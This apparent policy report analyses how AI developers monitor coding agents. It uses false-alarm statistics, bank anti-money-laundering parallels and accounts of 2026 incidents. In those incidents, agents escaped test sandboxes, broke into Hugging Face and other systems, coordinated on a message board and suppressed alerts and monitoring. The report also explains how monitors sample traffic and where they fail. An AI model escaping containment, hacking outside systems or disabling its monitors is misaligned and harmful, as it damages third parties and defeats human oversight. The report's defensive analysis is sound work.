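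OpenAI's evidence for the monitor's sensitivity was that it had flagged everything employees independently reported, as well as behaviour nobody had reported. This is reassuring about obvious breaches, but staff reports are a weak test of whether the monitor catches less obvious ones. Suppose agents commit 100 breaches, and staff could notice 20 of them but report only 10. A monitor that flags those 20 and 10 of the other 80 would catch everything staff reported and still miss 70% of the breaches.

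The number of reports matters too. If staff had made only five, a monitor with a sensitivity of 60% would have about an 8% chance of flagging all five. Comparing the two lists of breaches using capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate fish populations, would not help either. If one list contains everything on the other, the method implies that the longer list is complete, but whether it is complete is what the company needs to find out.

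Planting harmless breaches would be a better test. If the developer plants 50 and the monitor flags 45, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The planted breaches also have to resemble those that agents would really commit, which is harder than planting enough of them.

An AI monitor may share weaknesses with the agents it watches, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways. OpenAI said it runs several monitors, including older models, on each session. Using several monitors helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

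### False alarms when breaches are rare

Even a 0.1% false alarm rate can overwhelm a small team. Suppose a developer's agents run 10 million sessions a year and 100 of them contain a real breach. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag 90 of the breaches and about 10,000 harmless sessions. The table shows the effect of lower false alarm rates, assuming that a person needs ten minutes to check each alert and works 40 hours a week.

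| False alarm rate | Breaches flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 42 person-weeks |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 4.5 person-weeks |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 0.8 person-weeks |

The hypothetical company's launch reviews leave its five compliance officers 50 person-weeks a year for everything else. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, checking alerts would take 42 of those weeks. The officers would see about 111 false alerts for every real one, and people who have just dismissed a hundred alerts may well dismiss the next one even if it is real. At a rate of 0.001%, one officer could check a year's alerts in less than a week, and almost half of the alerts would be real.

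Better prevention lowers the share of alerts that are real. If technical controls cut real breaches from 100 to 10, the monitor flags nine of them but still raises about 10,000 false alerts at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A manager who saw that only about one alert in a thousand was real might conclude that the monitor had become useless, when the main change was that there were fewer breaches to find.

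A developer can usually reduce false alarms by making the monitor flag only the most suspicious cases, but then it catches fewer real breaches. It can also have a second, more careful monitor review every alert from the first. If the second monitor keeps 95% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, the company has about 86 real alerts and 100 false ones left to check, down from the original 90 and 10,000. This assumes that the second monitor can detect the first one's mistakes, which is less likely if both are versions of the same model.

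### How Bank of America set its alert threshold

Banks have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have. They must report transactions that look like money laundering, and large banks use software to search for them. In October 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America for failures in this work. The bank admitted to wilfully breaking the law, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*.

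The bank's software, Event Processor, gave each alert points and usually combined the alerts for each customer. Compliance Podcast Network's *BOA Part 2* explains that the bank normally opened an investigation only if the total reached 20 points within 13 months of the oldest active alert. After 13 months, an alert could stop counting even if nobody had looked into it. The bank had built the system partly because it had too few investigators for all the alerts.

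The bank's own tests gave it reason to doubt the threshold. In samples from two quarters of 2022, about 45% of cases scoring 19 points, which the bank did not investigate, needed a report to the authorities. In an earlier test of cases scoring 20 to 24 points, which it did investigate, about 34% needed one. The tests came from different periods, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the bank had found that cases it was ignoring were at least as suspicious as some it was investigating, and it left the threshold unchanged until December 2023.

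The bank then lowered the threshold to 10 or 12 points, depending on the case. A limited review of past alerts found nearly 8,900 reports that it should have filed under the old settings, covering about $4 billion of activity. The bank expected the new threshold to double monthly investigations and require about 750 more staff, plus 800 consultants to review past cases. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* describes a related penalty for the bank's brokerage business, which also filed numerous late reports after the change.

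Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) concludes that a bank should set its monitoring according to risk, not staff numbers. For most of the period, Bank of America had no objective limit on how many suspicious cases it was willing to miss. It justified a change in 2021 partly as "case load reduction". The bank probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars this way, less than the eventual penalty but spread over years when nobody could be sure a penalty would come.

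The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had raised the problem before, in a December 2024 order that listed transaction monitoring and models among the bank's unsafe practices. Vixio's *Latest Payments News* quotes the regulator as finding a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for opening an investigation.

An AI developer should first decide how many breaches it can accept missing, and then find the staff or improve the monitor, rather than raise the threshold until the alerts fit the team. A developer with 10,000 alerts and 50 spare person-weeks would be tempted to raise the threshold as the bank did, and could easily present this as an efficiency. Developers should also check some cases just below the threshold, as the bank did, and act on the results. Checking unflagged sessions at random would be almost useless. If the monitor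 misses 10 breaches in 10 million sessions, an officer who reads 1,000 unflagged sessions at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding any.

FinCEN also found that the bank had in effect left much of its detection to the police and other financial institutions. Legal 500 suggests treating a high share of cases that start with outside tips as a warning about the bank's own monitoring. An AI developer could easily track the share of breaches that it first hears about from customers, researchers or other companies.

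Software can also miss breaches because it never receives the records. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, FinCEN fined a US broker-dealer $125 million after the broker-dealer failed to fix faults in its automated monitoring that a 2018 settlement had identified. More than 50,000 foreign currency transfers, worth over $10 billion, went unmonitored. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring is small by comparison, at less than 0.1% of coding traffic, but it could still leave out as many as 10,000 sessions in 10 million. The unmonitored sessions came mainly from custom or local set-ups, which may well be riskier than average. OpenAI said it was working to close the gap.

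### How staff respond to electronic monitoring

Software that monitors coding agents also monitors staff, because it records what engineers ask the agents to do. Some of the best evidence on how this kind of monitoring changes people's behaviour comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants from five companies that adopted software to look for signs of theft in waiters' sales records. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the study could compare those that already had it with those that did not have it yet.

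Theft that the software could identify fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by roughly 7%. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently rather than from dishonest staff leaving. The reduction in theft is smaller than both the one Olken measured in Java and the 37.5% that monitoring had to achieve in the earlier example. The researchers did not assign the software at random, and some servers may have switched to kinds of theft that it couldn't detect. The increase in revenue is harder to explain that way, and it suggests close monitoring need not make people work less hard.

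Monitoring may have to continue for the benefit to last. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units that used electronic badges to record whether staff cleaned their hands when they should. Compliance rose substantially at first and later declined somewhat. When the individual monitoring ended, compliance fell below its level before the monitoring began.

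Staff may have come to see hand hygiene as something they did for the monitor. That would fit the laboratory games in which people gave less when someone controlled them, although the hospital study can't prove it. If an AI developer reads access logs closely for six months and then stops, its engineers may end up more careless than they were at the start. It would be safer to begin with monitoring that the company can keep running.

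Software that can search agent sessions for breaches could also search staff messages for leaks to journalists. A company has good reasons to protect model weights and security details. But the same search could identify an engineer who anonymously reported a skipped safety test, because it would show who had discussed the test that week. Staff who suspect this may stop reporting. A developer that wants to keep its reporting channel working should ban searches for the people who use it, put the ban in writing, and have someone outside management check that nobody runs them.

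### Software that gives compliance advice

Automation can reduce the cost of advice and review as well as detection. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to run safety tests, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and prepare the notices that regulators require. The first two would mostly help a company before release, and the last two afterwards.

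O'Keefe and Frazier focus mainly on when governments should regulate AI. They suggest that a law could include an "automatability trigger", so that it takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work below a set cost. This would protect small companies from expensive rules, but it would leave a gap in protection until the law took effect. Someone would also have to decide when the software was good enough, and companies that wanted to delay the law would have a reason to argue that it wasn't ready.

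In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), the law professor Paul Ohm predicts that AI will bring the cost of complying with most rules close to zero. He includes the cost of reading the rules, assessing risks, and writing documents, but not the cost of changing a product to meet the rules. If a hacking test shows that a coding agent is dangerous, software may write the report for almost nothing, but the company still has to fix the agent or delay the launch.

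Ohm also accepts that software can't fully replace work that a rule reserves for people, such as a review by the board, and that ambiguous rules will be hard to automate. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the second problem. Software could have found the phrase "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's framework within seconds, but it couldn't have settled what the company meant by it. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does. They also point out that costs have not fallen to zero yet, so the prediction offers little guidance on what to require in the meantime. Both papers are forecasts, and neither measures how well software does the work inside a company.

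Meta is the best-known developer to move toward automated reviews. Ohm cites press reports from 2025 that it would begin to automate "up to 90% of all risk assessments". If the hypothetical company automated 90% of its reviews, software would handle 27 of its 30 yearly launches and free 162 of the 180 person-weeks that reviews now take. Whether that is safe depends on which three launches people still review. If software chose those three, wrong answers from product teams could make it choose badly, as with Microsoft's questionnaire, so an officer should review a few of the automated approvals in full every month.

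Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 free tools that help companies work out what the EU's AI law requires of them. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on which uses are banned and which count as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the detailed duties, such as those on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and cybersecurity. A company could therefore learn from some of these tools that its product was high-risk, but not what the law then required it to do.

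The researchers also tested eight of the tools on six invented products and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, about 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is appropriate in legal advice, but the reports often didn't explain which missing fact would settle the question. Most sentences with words like "must" or "should" stated a duty without describing any practical step.

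One tool wrongly treated every use of real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban is narrower and concerns law enforcement. For the same question, a chatbot in the study wrongly classified a product as banned when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot replaced a wrong answer with a better one after the user objected, but a product manager could object in the same way until she got a wrong answer she preferred.

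Tao and colleagues gave these errors as examples and did not calculate an error rate. Only two of the 12 tools used AI, so the results are a poor guide to what a developer could build with its own best models. None of the tools checked whether the user's answers were complete and consistent before drawing a legal conclusion, which may be the most useful finding for such a developer.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for a newer tool, which reads companies' written answers about their AI systems and identifies specific gaps, such as a system that nobody monitors after release. The tool combines fixed rules with an AI model for unclear answers. It scored 0.831 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed gaps and false ones, compared with 0.533 for the best alternative. The fixed rules made no errors on the clearest cases, such as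 a company keeping its logs for less than the six months the law requires.

That test used only 41 questionnaire answers, containing 37 gaps, about nine systems, so a few different answers could have changed the score noticeably. The tool also relied on the companies' own descriptions, so in the invented launch it would need the computing cluster's records to detect that engineers were already using the agent.

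For now, the realistic time savings are in the routine parts of a review. If software that gathers test results and drafts the paperwork cut each review from six person-weeks to four, the hypothetical company would free 60 person-weeks a year. That is more than enough to check the 10,000 false alerts in the worst row of the table, or to have an officer attend far more design meetings. Such software would leave more time for both prevention and detection, but doesn't by itself determine how to divide that time between them.

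### Checks fast enough to stop an action

A fast enough check can stop a breach before it happens. Before an agent opens a database or sends a file, it submits the action to a system that compares it with the company's rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. A monitor that reads the same action a minute after it happens can only report it. OpenAI's 30-minute review was fast for a compliance department, but an agent can copy a great deal of data in that time. The next section covers how long the intrusions of 2026 went on before anyone noticed.

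*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes how a company could apply this idea to legal duties in general. An "Inspector" program would continuously check whether an AI system complies with the law, and a "Mechanic" program would repair any fault and trigger another check. Speed matters because a quick repair may prevent harm, and because the system may change before a slow check is finished. The Inspector also needs complete and current information, which Marino and Lane expect to be hard to supply.

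The paper proposes a design for future research and does not test a working system. Automatic repair seems the riskier half of the design for an AI developer. If the Inspector is wrong, the Mechanic might retrain a model that had no fault, and could introduce a fault that nobody has tested for. Blocking an action and waiting for a person is more modest and easier to undo.

With blocking, every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Suppose each of the 10 million sessions contains 50 actions, and the checking system wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. Engineers would face 500,000 mistaken blocks a year. Dealing with these at two minutes each would take more than 400 person-weeks, nearly twice the compliance team's total working time. Engineers would soon ask to have the system switched off, or find ways to work without it.

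The company can avoid most of this by blocking only actions that are hard to reverse, such as exporting model weights, connecting to an outside server or using a restricted password. If these make up 1% of actions, the same error rate produces 5,000 mistaken blocks and about four person-weeks of lost time. The other 99% can go ahead, and a slower monitor can check them afterwards.

Ordinary software could stop some of the breaches in this report without an AI model. Before a training run starts, it could check whether the grader has access to the model's reasoning, and block the run if it does. In the invented launch, the access system could likewise have withheld access until the hacking test was signed off. Engineers would then have had to wait in week 8, and the late test would have caused a delay instead of a breach, though a weak test could still have been signed off.

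## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems

OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on technical controls to keep models under test away from other people's computers. In 2026 those controls failed several times, and agents entered systems belonging to companies and a government. The harm then depended on how soon somebody noticed and whether they could stop the agents. The developers took between fifteen minutes and several months to notice.

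### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that only a few staff used. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. The sandbox failed, and agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. METR found that about 700 agents took part.

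According to a timeline OpenAI published in August, the agents reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July. They first took confidential data from Hugging Face on 11 July and were running commands on its servers that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access to several groups of servers. The intrusion lasted until 13 July.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems. Staff connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, 12 days after the agents reached the internet and nine days after the breach began.

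OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced that alert to the same kind of test, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

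These warnings make the 12-day detection lag harder to interpret. Some people at OpenAI had known since late May that agents could escape, but OpenAI says the significance of what the agents were doing was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Fixing that required a rule about who had to be told about an escape and when a test had to stop, not more log reading.

A closer review of the test beforehand might also have helped. The test's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. A reviewer who asked what a persistent agent would do with an impossible task might have removed them. The reviewer could hardly have predicted the software flaws the agents exploited, some of which were previously unknown.

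Monitoring the training runs might have helped even earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. Detecting this during training could have prevented the later attack. The Next Web also notes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, so it may not have covered the research model, which did most of the damage.

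### Intrusions that took months to find

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents also reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. California alleges that the models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It is unclear which of OpenAI's controls should have stopped the agents.

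Judging only by the months, detection took between one and three months, and the government may have waited up to two more to learn of the intrusion. The second delay matters because a system's owner can't check what an intruder took until it knows about the intrusion. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have shortened only the first delay.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic found the intrusions by reviewing records of past tests. The configuration of the tests should have kept the models away from real systems, but it failed to do so. The earliest intrusion seems to have gone unnoticed for about three months or longer.

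A careful pre-test review can catch a configuration error, because someone can compare the settings with the plan before the agent starts. Anthropic's review afterwards was still worth doing, since it revealed breaches that no one had noticed through ordinary monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

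Other developers may find more incidents if they search their own records. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing. In late September, Mother Jones relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or restrictions. Most were not public, and they had caused no known tangible harm. A count that large probably includes many trivial cases, so it isn't comparable with the handful of intrusions the companies have described in detail.

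### A training run flagged within fifteen minutes

In September, a network misconfiguration allowed a model in training at OpenAI to reach the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

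Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training.

| Incident | Control that failed | Who noticed | Detection lag | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's sandbox | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days from first internet access; 9 days from the start of the breach | OpenAI blocked the test, then shut down the research model |
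| Medicare portal, June | Unclear | OpenAI | 1 to 3 months | OpenAI told the government in September |
| Three organisations, from April | Configuration of Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, in a review of past tests | About 3 months or longer for the earliest | Anthropic disclosed the intrusions and later paused some work |
| OpenAI training run, September | Isolated training environment | OpenAI's automated monitoring | Within 15 minutes; a person began reviewing 3 minutes later | The run stopped about 2.5 hours after the alert; an 11-day training pause followed |

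The biggest known difference between July and September is whether OpenAI's behaviour monitors were running. They were off during the July tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The monitor OpenAI described in March covered almost all of its internal coding traffic, but a developer that watches its coding agents closely can still miss a breach in its test environment.

The drop in the lag from 12 days to 15 minutes is large enough to suggest that the monitors helped, but the two incidents don't show exactly how much. By September OpenAI's staff were expecting trouble, and a single model reaching the internet may be easier to recognise than hundreds of agents working together.

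### What the replay can show

OpenAI tested its newer monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident through it, and published the results in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on 29 October 2026. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

The system checks activity in stages, reserving the most resource-intensive checks for suspicious cases. Lightweight probes first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can examine the whole history. For sensitive work, software also compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

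The probes might miss a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen before, so OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, according to Diario TI. A breach confined to one piece of this traffic would have a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If it were spread over 20 pieces, each sampled independently, the reviewer would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Random checks are therefore better at finding long campaigns like the July attack than single harmful actions.

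A replay of a known incident is weaker evidence than a live detection, mainly because the engineers already know what happened. OpenAI expanded the system after studying the July attack, so the system may be better at recognising that attack than the next one. The recorded agents also can't react to the monitor, whereas live agents might change course after someone blocks them. A replay also doesn't show how many false alarms responders would have been handling when the real alert arrived.

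The sample is also a single attempt, and one success is statistically compatible with a monitor that catches anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of such attacks. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. An outside evaluator could get a more useful result by replaying incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen, mixed with thousands of harmless sessions.

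The September alert is stronger evidence because the monitors caught that breach without prior information about it. But the alert, which OpenAI publicised, is also subject to selection bias, because nobody could publicise an escape that everyone missed.

OpenAI's figures for the replay are also hard to match with its August timeline. If the replay started from the escape just after midnight on 8 July, an alert 30 minutes later would have come about 76 hours before the breach. A figure of just over 30 hours fits better with a later escape, which OpenAI dates to the night of 9 July. By then, agents had already run code in a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. If the replay started from that escape, the alert would have come in time to protect Hugging Face but too late for Modal's customer.

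### From the alert to a stopped agent

The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying the warning would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services. That assumes the responders would have decided to stop the test and been able to do it quickly, but on 27 June they had an alert and let the test continue.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool, according to The Next Web.

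The earlier formula for the loss from a breach assumes that harm ends when the company finds out. A more realistic version adds the response time *R*, the time from the company finding out until someone stops the breach:

(1 − *s*)(*H* + *r*(*T* + *R*)).

In September the detection lag, *T*, was at most 15 minutes, and the response time, *R*, was about 150 minutes by Forkast's figures. Halving *T* would have saved less than eight minutes, while halving *R* would have saved about 75. A developer in that position should improve its shutdown system before it buys a faster monitor.

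OpenAI has changed its rules so that staff pause an activity when in doubt, which they appear not to have done in June. In its August plan, the company expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It was also building tools to stop tests across the whole organisation, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. The failed shutdown in September shows that such tools need regular testing.

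The new default will interrupt some work needlessly. If nine out of ten severe alerts are false and staff can't rule out a third of those in time, 100 alerts would cause 30 needless pauses. That is a minor nuisance with a few alerts a year, but with hundreds, managers would be tempted to raise the alert threshold, as Bank of America did.

Agents may also interfere with the systems that monitor them. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A detection system therefore needs its own preventive controls, such as denying agents access to its credentials and off switch.

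### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on his allegations that OpenAI broke the law.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that the tests were under strict controls and constant oversight.

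The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, Bonta argues that such tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports this argument. By 7 July, its staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service, so it was reasonable to fear another escape, even if nobody could have identified the next flaw. The timeline doesn't show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

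Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK explains that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Without the total number of tests or a description of each case, we can't tell from the figure how often OpenAI's controls fail or whether its rivals do better.

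The state wants four remedies. The first is injunctions, which could require OpenAI to secure its test environments to prevent breaches, or to monitor them better to detect breaches. A judge could order both, and Bonta's complaint is about both weak safeguards and poor monitoring, which suggests that he wants both. The other three remedies would require OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. These would come after the harm and prevent later breaches only by deterring them.

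The penalties may not deter much. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count violations differently, such as by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation, which might make the total far higher. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably matter more to the company.

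Using the 80 reports against OpenAI could discourage other developers from keeping or sharing such records, as Arlen's theory predicts. Smaller penalties for promptly reported incidents would help, but California would still need to punish a company that recorded warnings and did nothing. Bonta's office says that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, so the company may have been less open than it appears from the 80 reports.

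OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that other labs have identified the problem too. But OpenAI could still have handled it badly, and the improvements Pusateri listed were made after July.

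### Training pauses and stronger isolation

The incidents led OpenAI to rely more on prevention and to expand its monitoring. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in training models for deployment, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. After the September escape it paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. During this pause, it decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

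A pause prevents every breach that the halted work could have caused, including those nobody foresaw. It also stops useful work, so a company can't rely on it for long. The timing of these pauses depended on detection. In July, OpenAI didn't connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own models until a week after the attack had ended. In September, it knew within minutes that its isolation had failed, so it could stop the work and repair the isolation before a similar attack happened.

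OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the repairs in October. The company had moved training and testing of its most advanced models into offline environments with several layers of isolation, and had used its strongest models to attack those environments. The attacking models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. This applies the planted-breach idea to prevention, since a developer that finds a gap this way can close it before an agent in a real training run uses it.

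The offline design also leaves fewer connections for an agent to attack. OpenAI had kept controlled connections open in the old design because some tests needed software packages or web pages. The offline design copies that material into a closed environment, which takes more preparation and may make some tests less realistic.

Better instructions may help too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the test fell by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. But developers will sometimes have to test a model without those restraints to find out the most it can do, and they must then rely on isolation and monitoring alone.

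Monitoring is still necessary with stronger isolation, because agents can make so many attempts. Suppose an environment has three independent barriers and an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each one. A single agent would get out once in a thousand attempts. If 700 agents each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 50%. Agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did in July, would be more likely to escape.
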